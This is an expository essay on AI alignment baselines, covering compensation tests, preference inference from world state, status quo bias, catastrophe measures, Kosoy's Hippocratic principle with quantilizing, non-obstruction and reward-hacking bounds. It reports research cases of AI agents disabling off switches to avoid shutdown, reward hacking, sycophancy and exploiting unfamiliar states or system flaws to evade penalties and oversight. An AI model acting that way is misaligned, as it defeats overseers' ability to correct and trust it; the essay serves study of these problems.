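In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test. A change passes Kaldor's version if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. Ada gains 6 from vacuuming at night, so she could do Ben a favour that is worth 3 to him and sets her back 3, leaving her ahead by 3 and him ahead by 1. A change passes Hicks's version if the losers could not offer the winners enough to give it up. Ben would offer at most 2 and Ada would want at least 6, so vacuuming at night passes this version too.

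If Ada does Ben the favour, the arrangement is an ordinary Pareto improvement. The compensation test matters only when she doesn't, and then Ben just loses sleep. Sometimes compensation isn't possible, as with the patients the risky drug kills. When gains are measured in money, the test also favours the rich, who can offer more for the same amount of quiet.

In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky found that Kaldor's test can approve a change and then, once the change has happened, approve changing back. Suppose Ada and Ben share a garden. Ada values a basket of apples at 2 and a basket of pears at 1, while Ben values apples at 1 and pears at 2. Today the garden yields six baskets of apples and three of pears, mostly on Ben's side. The robot could replant it to yield three baskets of apples and six of pears, mostly on Ada's side.

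| Garden | Ada's baskets | Ben's baskets | Value to Ada | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it is today | 1 apple | 5 apple, 3 pear | 2 | 11 |
| Replanted | 3 apple, 5 pear | 1 pear | 11 | 2 |
| Replanted, if Ada compensated Ben | 2 apple | 1 apple, 6 pear | 4 | 13 |
| As it is today, if Ben compensated Ada | 6 apple | 3 pear | 12 | 6 |

Replanting passes the test, because Ada could share the new harvest so that both are better off than today, with 4 and 13 instead of 2 and 11. Once the robot has replanted, going back passes too, because Ben could share the old harvest so that they have 12 and 6 instead of 11 and 2. If neither actually compensates the other, a robot that uses this test will replant the garden every year, because each change counts as an improvement on doing nothing, as it did for the robot that kept opening and closing the tap.

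Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and changing back would fail it. Under this rule, the robot leaves the garden alone. But W. M. Gorman showed in 1955 that when there are more than two options, this stricter test can still approve a series of changes that leads back to the starting point.

Adding up values avoids the cycle. The garden is worth 13 in total before and after replanting, so the robot gains nothing by doing it. But adding requires a common scale, and it isn't obvious how to convert Ada's 2 and Ben's 2 into the same unit.

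Cederborg examines one way of putting everyone's values on a common scale, which is to stretch or shrink each person's values until they all have the same variance across the available options. This gives enormous influence to a person who cares about only one option and considers all others equally bad. With 10,000 options, rescaling makes that person's favourite worth 100 more than any other option. For someone whose values are spread evenly, the best and worst options are only about 3.5 apart, so the person with one favourite can outvote 28 people like that. With more than about 10²¹ options, which isn't many for an AI choosing among all possible arrangements of the world, the same person outvotes 8 billion.

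Voting doesn't require measuring people's preferences on a common scale, but it ignores how strongly people feel. Cederborg imagines a majority of 51% who agree about everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49%. The AI would do so under any voting rule that picks the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. In ordinary politics, a majority that cared so little would hold back because persecuting nearly half the population could start a civil war, but a powerful enough AI would remove that risk.

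## The present and the default future as reference points

A Pareto test protects whatever each person would have had without the AI, however they came to have it. Suppose Ben sleeps in the one warm bedroom because he moved in first. A plan that gives the room to Ada, who feels the cold more, fails the test, but if Ada had moved in first, a plan that gave the room to Ben would fail. A designer who uses the existing arrangement as the reference point should have some reason to think that it is good, or at least that departures from it tend to be bad.

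Ada's family has lived in the house for years, and most things in it are where they are because somebody put them there on purpose. If a robot moved twenty of them at random, the house would almost certainly get worse. Lindner and colleagues split the ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat everything else. They say a penalty on large changes can approximate the second part, because the environment already suits people.

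### What a room shows about its owner

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turned this idea into a method. In its example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. The robot can see that the vase is unbroken even though Alice has been walking around the room. She was probably avoiding it, so she probably wants it unbroken.

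The designer first lists features of the room, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them. The program doesn't know the weights, θ. For any guess at them, it works out how Alice would probably have moved, assuming that she nearly always takes an action that is much better than the others and chooses almost at random between actions that are about equally good. It then adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in s₀, the state the robot sees:

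p(s₀ | θ) = the sum, over all paths ending in s₀, of p(path | θ)

The program adjusts the weights to make this probability as high as possible. The robot then maximizes a mix of the inferred reward and the one its designer wrote.

Suppose Ada has crossed her hall ten times, and each time one of two equally short routes would have knocked over a vase. If she didn't care about the vase, it would have a one in 1,024 chance of still being whole. If she cared enough to take the bad route only once in 100 crossings, it would have a 90% chance. An unbroken vase is therefore about 900 times as likely if she cares. After a single crossing, it would be only about twice as likely. An unbroken vase in a room she never enters is no evidence either way.

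Shah and colleagues compared their method with three other agents in small grid worlds. One followed only the reward it had been given, one also lost points for any change from the starting features, and one used relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

| World | Stated reward only | Penalty for change from the start | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
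| A toy train runs past and breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Alice wants apples picked, but the stated reward is zero | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| The train needs a battery, but the stated reward covers only the door | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A vase stands far from Alice's usual path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The agent with the penalty for change broke the toy train at once to keep it where it was. In the battery world, the train stops unless somebody puts in a new battery. The train was running and one of the two batteries was already gone, so the program inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and the robot delivered the second battery. Both penalties treated using the battery as a side effect. An agent that used the current state of the room as its baseline missed the evidence in that state for doing something.

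The method failed with the distant vase because Alice would never have walked past it. When the researchers stopped giving the program Alice's starting position, it considered paths that passed the vase, and the robot avoided the vase. The program also needs a rough figure for how long Alice has been there. If that figure is too high, the program still protects the vases, but two apples picked in 100 steps suggest that Alice doesn't care about apples.

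Shah and colleagues point out that people also want things they never arranged. For example, the air contains oxygen in spite of human activity, so the program would not infer that people want it. They add that the inferred reward usually favours the state the robot started in, which conflicts with any task that requires change. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the method to simulated robots by working backwards from a state to the actions that could have led to it. The extended method performed fairly well given only a few states, but the paper concluded that such information can't fully replace a reward supplied by people.

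The inference also depends on what the program assumes people could have changed. Ada's window frame has been draughty for ten years. If the program assumes she could have sealed it on any afternoon, it will infer that she likes fresh air. But if she can't climb the ladder needed to reach it, the draught isn't evidence of what she likes.

### Keeping what one has

People also keep things because they already have them. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) tested this by giving 486 students hypothetical choices. In one version of a question, the student has inherited money and can invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. In the other versions, a large part of the inheritance is already in one of these, and switching costs almost nothing. Students chose an option more often when it was the one they already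 held. The effect was stronger when there were more options and weaker when a student had a strong preference.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser used an election as a metaphor to show the size of the effect. In a two-candidate race that would be tied without an incumbent, the incumbent would win 59% to 41%. With four otherwise equal candidates, the incumbent would get 38.5% and each challenger 20.5%.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers that illustrates the same point with real households. One group had much more reliable service than the other, and each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the reliable group, 60.2% wanted to keep their service, and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the unreliable group, 58.3% wanted to keep theirs, and 5.8% preferred the reliable service.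 An assistant that inferred each household's preferences from its current service would match what most households said they wanted, but it would largely be recording which service they happened to have. The groups may have differed in other ways, though Bostrom and Ord note that further experiments on status quo bias have ruled out many alternative explanations.

One source of the bias is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an economist who bought wine at $10 a bottle that would later fetch $200 at auction. He would neither sell a bottle at that price nor buy another, so a bottle's value to him depends on whether he already owns it.

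Some attachment to what one already has is reasonable. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90% declined to swap. Perhaps they had grown fond of their gift. If Ada is fond of her worn armchair, she loses something when it is replaced with a better one, and the robot should count that loss. But the loss belongs in the value function as a fact about Ada, so it gives no reason to protect the cupboard she dislikes.

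The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used a problem that Bostrom and Ord retell to show how much the zero point can matter. A disease will kill 600 people if nobody acts. Two groups of subjects chose between the same two options, described differently. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. The other group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody dies, and 78% took the gamble.

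"200 people will be saved" describes the result relative to the default future, in which everybody dies, while "400 people will die" describes it relative to the present, in which everybody is alive. Each reference point is a status quo, and the subjects' choice depended on which one the wording suggested.

An agent that counts losses double can switch in a similar way. If the reference point is 600 deaths, both programmes have an expected value of +200, so the agent is indifferent. If the health service has already adopted the certain programme, the default is 200 survivors. The gamble then offers a one-third chance of 400 more survivors and a two-thirds chance of 200 fewer. With the loss doubled, its expected value is about −133, so the agent rejects it.

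### The reversal test

Many people expect that a safe treatment to raise human intelligence would make the world worse overall. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether lowering intelligence would make it better. Most would say no, which commits them to the view that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few points on a curve are local optima, so anyone who holds this view should explain why the present level is one. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

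A designer can apply the test to a baseline. Suppose Ada's thermostat is set to 17 degrees and the robot loses a point for every degree it moves the dial either way. That penalty makes sense only if 17 is about right for Ada. If 16 would be worse for her and the designer can't explain why 18 would be worse too, the designer has no reason to keep the dial at 17.

One way to meet the challenge is to show that some process has already picked a good value. Bostrom and Ord accept this for the ratio of heart size to body size, which evolution has had time to adjust. They say such an argument works only if the trait has the same role and trade-offs now as it did then, evolution has had time to find the best value, and what evolution selects for matches what is good for people. The argument fails for a sweet tooth, which helped when food was scarce but does harm now that sugary food is always within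 reach.

The argument from Shah and colleagues has the same form, with people's choices in place of evolution, and similar conditions apply. If Ada turns the dial herself and could change it any day, 17 degrees is good evidence of what she wants. If she chose it before she developed arthritis, or a previous owner set it and she has never found the dial, it is poor evidence. Reading preferences from the world can therefore supply the explanation that the reversal test requires, but only one feature at a time, so it doesn't justify protecting everything in the house equally.

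Another objection is that an improvement may not be worth the disruption of changing. Few people doubt that the metric system is better, but the United States might still be right not to switch. Bostrom and Ord reply that people easily overstate this disruption, which happens once, while the benefits are permanent. If installing a new boiler causes a week of disruption worth −20 and then brings a benefit of 3 a year, the total benefit exceeds the disruption in the seventh year. A designer can count the disruption as part of the value of the change without giving the old boiler any special status.

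The objection from risk is that the unknown losses from a change might be far larger than the gains. Bostrom and Ord reply that surprises can also be good, so uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans who could not have foreseen music or medicine, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The objection has more force for an AI than this reply allows. Designers add a baseline because they don't trust the agent's estimate of what is better, and an agent with a faulty estimate will seek out changes that only look good.

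The test doesn't always favour change. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles, so keeping people's present height passes the test. The test is also less conclusive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one.

### Two kinds of status quo

To deal with transition costs and risk together, Bostrom and Ord add a second thought experiment, the double reversal test. A chemical in the water supply will cause mild brain damage. Doctors have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it, and it seems clear that people should use it. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will become more intelligent than they have ever been. Nobody would want to add the chemical back to the water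 to prevent this. So the higher level is better than the old one, and the therapy would have been worth having even without the chemical.

The example separates two meanings of "status quo", the present level and what will happen if nobody intervenes. Suppose intelligence starts at 100, the poison lowers it by 10, and the therapy raises it by 10.

| What guides the decision | While the poison is there | After it has gone |
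|---|---|---|
| Penalty for any change from the present level | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty for any departure from what would happen anyway | 90 | 100 |
| Bostrom and Ord's judgement | 100 | 110 |

An agent that protects the present level gives people the therapy but later poisons the water, while one that protects the default future withholds the therapy, so neither reaches 110. An agent that scores changes by their value, with the default future as its zero point, reaches 110. Giving the therapy when the poison arrives scores +10, and adding more poison later scores −10. Although the default future is a poor outcome to preserve, it works as a zero point if the agent can tell better from worse.

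### When the world is getting better

The default future differs most from the present when things are improving. In Marklund and colleagues' grid, future improvement accounts for 3.7 of the baseline value of 7.8.

An agent that freezes the grid gets only 4.1, although nothing is ever worse than on the day the agent arrived. Its score is 0 relative to the present but −3.7 relative to having no agent, because people would otherwise have moved the state closer to the square they like. No agent could make up a loss of that size elsewhere on this grid. The reward is never above 1 a step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the most anyone can earn is 10, which is 2.2 more than with no agent.

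Marklund and colleagues also wanted to measure how bad such a loss is. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than no robot, but that isn't a catastrophe. They add a second reference point, orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Formally, it is the average value of the simplest random course of events that is independent of people's preferences, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can generate.

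On the grid, orthogonal value is 0. The reward is a hill around the liked square minus an equal hill around a disliked one, and either square could be anywhere, so a path chosen without knowing where they are gains as much on average as it loses. For any η (eta) between 0 and 1, a performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

The degree is the largest η for which this holds, so it gives how far the agent has fallen from the baseline towards a world unrelated to human wishes. For the agent that freezes the grid, it is

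η = (7.8 − 4.1) / (7.8 − 0) ≈ 0.47

The agent has destroyed nearly half of what people had and could expect. Breaking a vase, if that lowered the value from 7.8 to 7.7, would have a degree of 0.01. Because orthogonal value is 0 here, the degree for a freeze is the share of the baseline value that lies in future improvement. If future improvement were worth 37 instead of 3.7, freezing everything would have a degree of 0.9. These figures average over what the designer doesn't know, including where the liked square is, so they measure a way of building agents rather than a single run.

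Marklund and colleagues concede that nobody would call any path through the grid a catastrophe. They use Minecraft to argue for the scale. A short program can fill a Minecraft world with random blocks or with nothing but air. Neither world contains a city, and a short program is very unlikely to produce one, so orthogonal value is roughly the value of losing everything people have built. That outcome is still far better than the worst case. If the designer had a phobia of spiders, the worst case would be a city in which every building looked like a giant spider, which a short program is also very unlikely to produce.

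The same researchers used a different zero point a few months earlier. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines "contemporary value" as the best that a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. It describes this as useless but benign, and as the value of the designer's position before deploying any AI. On the grid, the best such policy is to stay put, because people have already brought the state close to where they want it. Contemporary value would then be 4.1, and by this definition the agent that froze the grid would have done no harm. The two definitions give the same zero point only if the world would not change without the agent.

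### When the default is bad

If things were getting worse, the same frozen grid would look like an achievement.

| Course of things without the agent | Value without the agent | Value if the agent freezes the grid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 7.8 | 4.1 | −3.7 |
| Standing still | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Worsening by the same amount | 0.4 | 4.1 | +3.7 |

When the default future is bad, an agent can easily improve on it, and doing so is weak evidence that the agent is good. In the bottom row, an agent could throw away half of the present value, leaving the grid at 2, and still score 1.6 more than doing nothing. In the disease problem, a programme that saved one person out of 600 would count as good.

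Marklund and colleagues treat a bad default as a contrived case in which people start near the disliked square and keep making things worse. They say their scale has meaning only when baseline value is above orthogonal value. With a baseline of −2, an agent that halved the damage to −1 would be rated 0.5-catastrophic even though it helped. Particular things often get worse on their own, though human activity as a whole may tend to improve the world, as they assume. Roofs leak and diseases spread, and people often use machines to deal with such problems.

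In the LessWrong discussion of the car approaching the red light, the commenter adamShimi pointed out that the baseline is sometimes what should happen and sometimes what should not, as when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. The commenter asked whether an impact measure should give the baseline a value, so that an agent would be penalized for changing a good default but free to change a bad one. Krakovna, writing as Vika, replied that the baseline is what happens by default, not what should happen, and that it serves to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. For example, if nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

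That answer works for a penalty, which is meant to keep the agent from causing changes of its own. It doesn't carry over to the definition of a good action, which uses the same baseline to give credit. We can't judge an agent's quality from the fact that it beat the default unless we also know how good the default was.

The commenter then suggested comparing with the current state. That would help in the car example, because the pedestrian is alive now. Alex Turner liked the idea but replied that it gives an agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown. A robot that accepts shutdown loses the ability to pursue any of its other goals, so it receives the largest possible penalty when compared with the present. Accepting shutdown changes nothing relative to the default future, in which the owner switches the robot off anyway.

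In small-world tests by Turner and colleagues, the agent with the starting-state baseline disabled its off switch. The agents that Krakovna and colleagues tested with the same baseline did not, so the incentive to disable the switch doesn't always lead an agent to do it.

Turner also suggested training a deliberately "dumber" policy to stand in for inaction at each step, which would help the baseline reflect what should normally happen. Krakovna said earlier in the thread that specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures are generally meant to avoid.

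## Requiring the agent to do no worse than its absence

When an agent works for someone who is already doing the job, the baseline is what that person would do without the agent, so nobody has to write it out. A designer can then give the agent some other goal and use the comparison only as a limit. The agent pursues the goal but must never leave the user worse off than she would have been alone. The goal, rather than the comparison with the baseline, then determines which actions are good.

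### The Hippocratic principle

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a limit of this kind in March 2021, in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*. Her Hippocratic principle says that an AI should not make things worse, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. Kosoy argues for it by considering someone who has an AI that satisfies the principle and can either run it or keep thinking about better designs. As far as that person can tell, running it is at least as good as continuing to think.

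Her formula, slightly rewritten, is

for every T: the average over υ of max(0, V_υ(T) if the user acts − V_υ(T) if the AI acts) ≤ ε

Here υ (upsilon) is one way the world might be, including what the user wants and would do. The average uses the AI's probabilities for these worlds. T is the time of the comparison, and V_υ(T) is the value of the situation at that time as the user in world υ would judge it, averaged over chance events in that world. The tolerance ε is a small number.

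The "max" keeps only the shortfalls, so gains in one possible world can't offset losses in another. Suppose Ada has asked the robot to look after her tomato plants. The robot thinks there is a 90% chance that they are too dry, in which case extra water has a value of +10, and a 10% chance that they are already too wet, in which case it has a value of −20. A robot that waters the plants is beneficial by Marklund and colleagues' threshold, which averages over such uncertainty, because the average value is +7. Kosoy's formula counts 0 for the first world and 20 for the second, which makes an average shortfall of 2. If ε is 0.1, that shortfall is too large, and the robot has to feel the soil first or leave the watering to Ada.

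The formula averages over chance before it takes the "max", so gains and losses within a single world still cancel. If the AI is sure of the odds, the risky drug from earlier passes when compared with no treatment, although a measure of harm would count the patients the drug kills.

The limit must hold for every T, so the agent that deleted customer records as it copied them breaks it even if it always finishes, because somebody could have stopped it partway. An agent that copies everything before it deletes anything can satisfy the limit.

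Counting only shortfalls also favours whatever the user does now. Suppose Ada waters in the evening, and the robot thinks it 60% likely that mornings are better by 10 and 40% likely that they are worse by 10. Switching gains 2 on average but has an average shortfall of 4. If Ada had always watered in the morning, switching to evenings would have an average shortfall of 6. With a tolerance of 1, the robot keeps whichever habit Ada already has. Economists have found a related problem with a criterion that gives more weight to lives lost than to lives saved. Strzalecki (2026), in *Hippocratic utility and Status Quo Bias*, doesn't dispute the ethical motive for the criterion, but uses an example with an old default drug to argue that it applies much less widely than it first appears.

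### The best of five samples

An AI can satisfy the principle by never acting. In Kosoy's set-up, the AI and the user share one output channel, such as a keyboard, and at every step the AI either acts or hands the decision to the user. If it always hands the decision over, the result is exactly what the user would have achieved alone. Kosoy's answer is to have the AI also maximize what it expects the user to value, subject to the principle, so it has a reason to act whenever it can do so safely.

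She sketched a method to show that this is possible. The user keeps reporting a timeline, meaning the user's chances of having succeeded or failed at the task within an hour, a day or a month if she goes on alone. The AI watches the user work and learns what she tends to do and which actions make her timeline more hopeful. Taking whatever action leads to the most hopeful report would be dangerous, since a report can be hopeful because the AI has misled the user or somebody has hacked the input.

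The method therefore uses quantilizing. Given a thousand possible courses of action, a quantilizer picks one at random from, say, the best hundred, whereas a maximiser would take the best one. The thousand must be drawn from a base distribution, which here is the user's own habits. If the user would do something disastrous with probability p and the agent picks from the best fraction q, the agent's probability of disaster is at most p/q, because in the worst case every disastrous option falls within that fraction. If p is 1% and q is 10%, the bound is 10%.

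In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes explains the method with a variant in which the AI draws five samples of what the user might do in the next hour and picks the one it expects to make her most hopeful. Suppose she correctly believes she has a 99% chance of not failing within the hour. The AI can choose a disastrous hour only if it has drawn one, and the chance that at least one of the five samples is disastrous is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The risk therefore rises from 1% to at most 4.9%, but the AI can make a much better choice among the other hours.

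Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much better the AI's choice is. Suppose the user has a 40% chance of eventually succeeding after an ordinary hour without disaster, and no chance after a disaster. Working alone, she has a 39.6% chance. The table shows how good the AI's chosen hours must be to match that 39.6% in the worst case.

| Samples the AI draws | Greatest risk of disaster in the hour | Chance of success needed after a good hour |
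|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 41.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 65.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | Impossible (above 100%) |

A small improvement is enough if the AI draws five samples, but no improvement is large enough if it draws a hundred, so in that case it should draw fewer or let the user carry on.

The method considers only the next hour because people want help with hard tasks, and on a hard task the user expects to fail eventually. If she gives herself a 60% chance of eventual failure, the best of five samples could fail with probability 99%, so the bound gives almost no protection. Byrnes first summarised the method using the user's chance of eventual success, then corrected this to her chance of not failing soon.

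The AI then repeats the procedure. Let V be the user's chance of success if she went on alone from now. If she goes on alone, V stays the same on average from one hour to the next. The AI takes over for an hour only if it can show that V will, on average, be at least as high at the end of the hour as at the start. Any gains accumulate, so after any number of hours the user's expected chance of success is no lower than when she started, provided that her reports are sound.

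A series of small steps might still lead to a result the user would never have reached in a single step. An AI pursuing a distant outcome could choose, each hour, whichever ordinary-looking action brought that outcome closer. Kosoy's method avoids this by ranking the samples according to the user's own judgement at the end of each hour, so the AI has no distant outcome to pursue.

A quantilizer's safety comes from its base distribution. If that distribution is uniform over all possible actions, nothing keeps the AI close to what a cautious person would do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizing over a uniform distribution among the decision rules its power-seeking results cover.

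The choice of policies to sample from also matters. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. Suppose a broken sensor in the cellar reports that the whole house is spotless. A robot that picks at random among its highest-scoring policies will then pick among different ways of reaching the cellar. The paper instead favours policies that draw reward from many different states, since those are less likely to depend on a corrupt one, and proves a limit on how much the resulting agent can lose.

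### Every goal the user might have

Kosoy's formula needs probabilities for what the user wants. In 2020, Alex Turner had proposed a related test, called non-obstruction, that uses only a list of goals people might turn out to have. For each goal, the designer compares a world in which the AI is on with one in which it is off. In both, people pursue that goal in whatever way they actually would. The AI is non-obstructive if

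V_g(AI on) ≥ V_g(AI off), for every goal g on the list

where V_g is how well things go for people with goal g, rather than for the agent, as in attainable utility.

Suppose that Ada's family has a garden and might want vegetables, flowers or a paved yard.

| | Vegetables | Flowers | Paved yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI off | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| AI that always plants flowers | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| AI that does what the family asks | 9 | 9 | 9 |

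The first AI is excellent if it guessed correctly and obstructive if it didn't. The second passes the test no matter what the family wants. An AI that starts by planting flowers could also pass, if the family could easily correct it or switch it off. This is why Turner saw the test as an argument for AI systems that people can correct.

Whether an AI passes depends on which goals are on the list. Without the goal of a paved yard, an AI could dig up every path and still pass, and with a fanatic's goals included, perhaps no AI would pass. The designer also has to predict how people would act on goals they don't have. If another system would wreck the garden while the AI was off, the AI would pass for every goal by doing slightly less damage.

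Turner noted that Kosoy's Hippocratic principle differs from his test because it judges the AI by the user's beliefs. Suppose the AI delays planting because it alone foresees a frost. Ada ends up better off than she would with the AI switched off, so it passes Turner's test. By her own beliefs, though, the delay has lost her two weeks of growth, at least until the frost arrives. Kosoy's principle also applies at every moment, so an AI that was worth switching on still violates it if switching it off would now be better.

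### Improving on a known policy

Reinforcement learning has a similar guarantee, known as safe policy improvement, for cases in which someone has kept records of an existing policy. A hospital, for instance, might have years of treatment decisions and results but no wish to let a program experiment. From the records alone, the program has to produce a new policy for which

V(new policy) ≥ V(old policy) − a small margin, with probability at least 1 − δ

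where δ is the chance of error that the hospital will accept. One common approach is to copy the old policy wherever the records are thin and to depart from it only where they are plentiful.

Suppose the family knows from long experience that the robot's usual route gets Ada's tablet to her on time on 90% of evenings. The robot has also gone through the garden on 20 evenings and was never late. The garden route's true on-time rate could still be as low as 86%, since a route with that rate would produce 20 successes in a row about one time in 20. With δ at 5%, the robot has to keep to its usual route. After 29 evenings without a failure, the lowest plausible rate is just over 90%, and the robot may switch. If it has never gone through the garden, the records can't justify the change, however good the route is.

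Records of rewards are only useful if the rewards measure the right thing. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) uses a reference policy to deal with rewards that don't. Reward hacking usually means that an agent scores well on the reward its designer wrote while doing badly at what the designer wanted, but it is hard to decide how badly the agent must do to count. In the paper's definition, the written reward, or proxy, must be correlated with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

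Their central result puts a lower limit on how much the true reward improves:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The correlation between the two rewards is r, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy in the time it spends on each state and action. The part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward can mislead the agent only to the extent that the agent visits states or takes actions that are rare under the reference policy.

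Suppose r is 0.8. A policy that stays fairly close to the reference, with χ² at 1, and raises the proxy by 0.8 has a guaranteed true gain of at least (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 0.25. For a bolder policy that raises the proxy by 2 but has a χ² of 25, the lower bound on the true gain is −1.25, so it isn't guaranteed to do better than the reference despite its higher proxy score.

The usual way to keep an agent near a reference is to compare their actions in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how much time the two policies spend in each state taking each action, because small differences in action can add up. A car that steers slightly too far left may choose nearly the same angle as a careful driver at every moment and still end up in a ditch, where the careful driver spends no time. On several standard tests of reward hacking, training with their penalty led to better true reward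 in every environment. With the usual penalty on actions, it was hard in some environments to find a setting that prevented hacking and still allowed a worthwhile improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

By this definition, an agent that cheats its way to a high proxy score hasn't hacked its reward if it earns even slightly more true reward than the reference.

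### A poor or unknown reference

The protection also weakens when the reference is bad. If the user has a 20% chance of disaster in the next hour, the best of five samples may have a 67% chance. A Hippocratic assistant guarantees a careless driver only a journey no worse than one driven carelessly. The assistant can drive better, and its goal gives it a reason to, but the guarantee doesn't require it.

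Often nobody knows what the user would have done without the agent. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* discusses a study that found chatbots 49% more sycophantic than humans, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. The humans in the study were largely anonymous strangers online, such as Reddit users judging other people's quarrels. But someone who doesn't ask a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister may ask a friend, who may take her side even more readily than the chatbot would. To show that a chatbot leaves its users no worse off, a designer would need to compare its advice with the friend's, which nobody recorded.

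An AI can learn a user's habits by watching her, but only incompletely. According to *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, all leading language models learn from rewards, with a penalty for straying from a purely predictive base policy. The paper shows that this penalty stops being reliable for an advanced agent when the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do.

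The usual penalty is KL divergence, which equals ln(1/p) when the agent always takes an action to which the base policy gives probability p. In a familiar situation, the base policy may give a destructive action a probability of one in a million, so the penalty is 13.8. In a situation unlike any in its data, a careful prediction of what the trusted person would do is more uncertain and might give the same action a probability of one in a hundred, so the penalty is only 4.6. An agent that benefits from the action therefore has a reason to seek out unfamiliar situations, where the penalty is smaller.

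Kosoy proposes that the AI handle unfamiliar situations by delegation, taking only actions that it is fairly confident the user could take and otherwise letting the user decide. This matters most for irreversible mistakes, which Kosoy calls traps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her overview of her research programme, explains that standard guarantees for learning agents assume there are no traps, since an agent that tries everything will eventually try those too. Delegation avoids this problem, but it takes the user's time and works only if the user is good at avoiding traps.

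### When the user is wrong

The method relies on the user's judgement twice, to estimate the risk of the next hour and to rate the result. If she puts the risk at 1% and it is really 10%, the best of five samples may be disastrous 41% of the time. The AI also picks the sample it expects her to rate highest, so it will tend to find samples she overrates. In chess, a computer calculates so much further ahead than a person that many moves that look good to both may be good for reasons the person has misunderstood.

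One reply is that checking a solution is often easier than finding it, so a user can leave the search to the AI and judge the results herself. When she can't judge a move, she may still know how the AI found it, and if it came from an exhaustive search, she has good reason to trust it without understanding it. An AI limited to moves its user might have made will play worse than one without the limit.

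Byrnes has a more general doubt. Kosoy wants to prove that the AI does well by its objective and to infer from this that it won't, for example, seize control of its off switch, since that would lower its score. This argument seems too easy to Byrnes. He expects that an AI capable enough to out-predict its user will have to plan and pursue aims in its own thinking, and that nobody will be able to prove it does well without first dealing directly with the possibility that those aims are wrong. Kosoy replies that a proof in cryptography covers every possible attack without listing them, so long as its assumptions hold. She agrees that reaching such a proof for AI would take a lot of hard work.

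One assumption is that the AI affects the world only through the shared channel. The proof would not cover an AI that used a flaw in the operating system to send its own messages. Kosoy has suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow.

Kosoy's 2023 overview puts forward a different protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, which she designed to learn the user's values reliably and act on them.

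### People outside the bargain

The Hippocratic principle protects the user, and protects other people only as far as the user cares about them. If Ada wants to be rid of her neighbour's dog, an assistant that does no worse than Ada would, judged by her own beliefs, may help her get rid of it.

For a project that builds a very powerful AI, Kosoy proposed a wider commitment, not to make anyone "predictably regret supporting the project or not opposing it". The baseline is again a world without something, here the support or tolerance that people gave the project. She is more confident in this rule than in the others in her plan. Those include compensating economies that the project disrupts and obeying international law, with two exceptions, one of them for preventing a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war.

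A critic in the same thread pointed out that the rule allows punishing everyone who failed to support the project, because nobody who supported it would regret having done so. If two such projects were competing, a bystander couldn't know which one to support to be safe. Kosoy agreed that a commitment against threats should be explicit. Like the Pareto test, the rule also has trouble with fanatics. Somebody whose main wish is that no powerful AI exist will regret not having opposed the project, however well it treats them.

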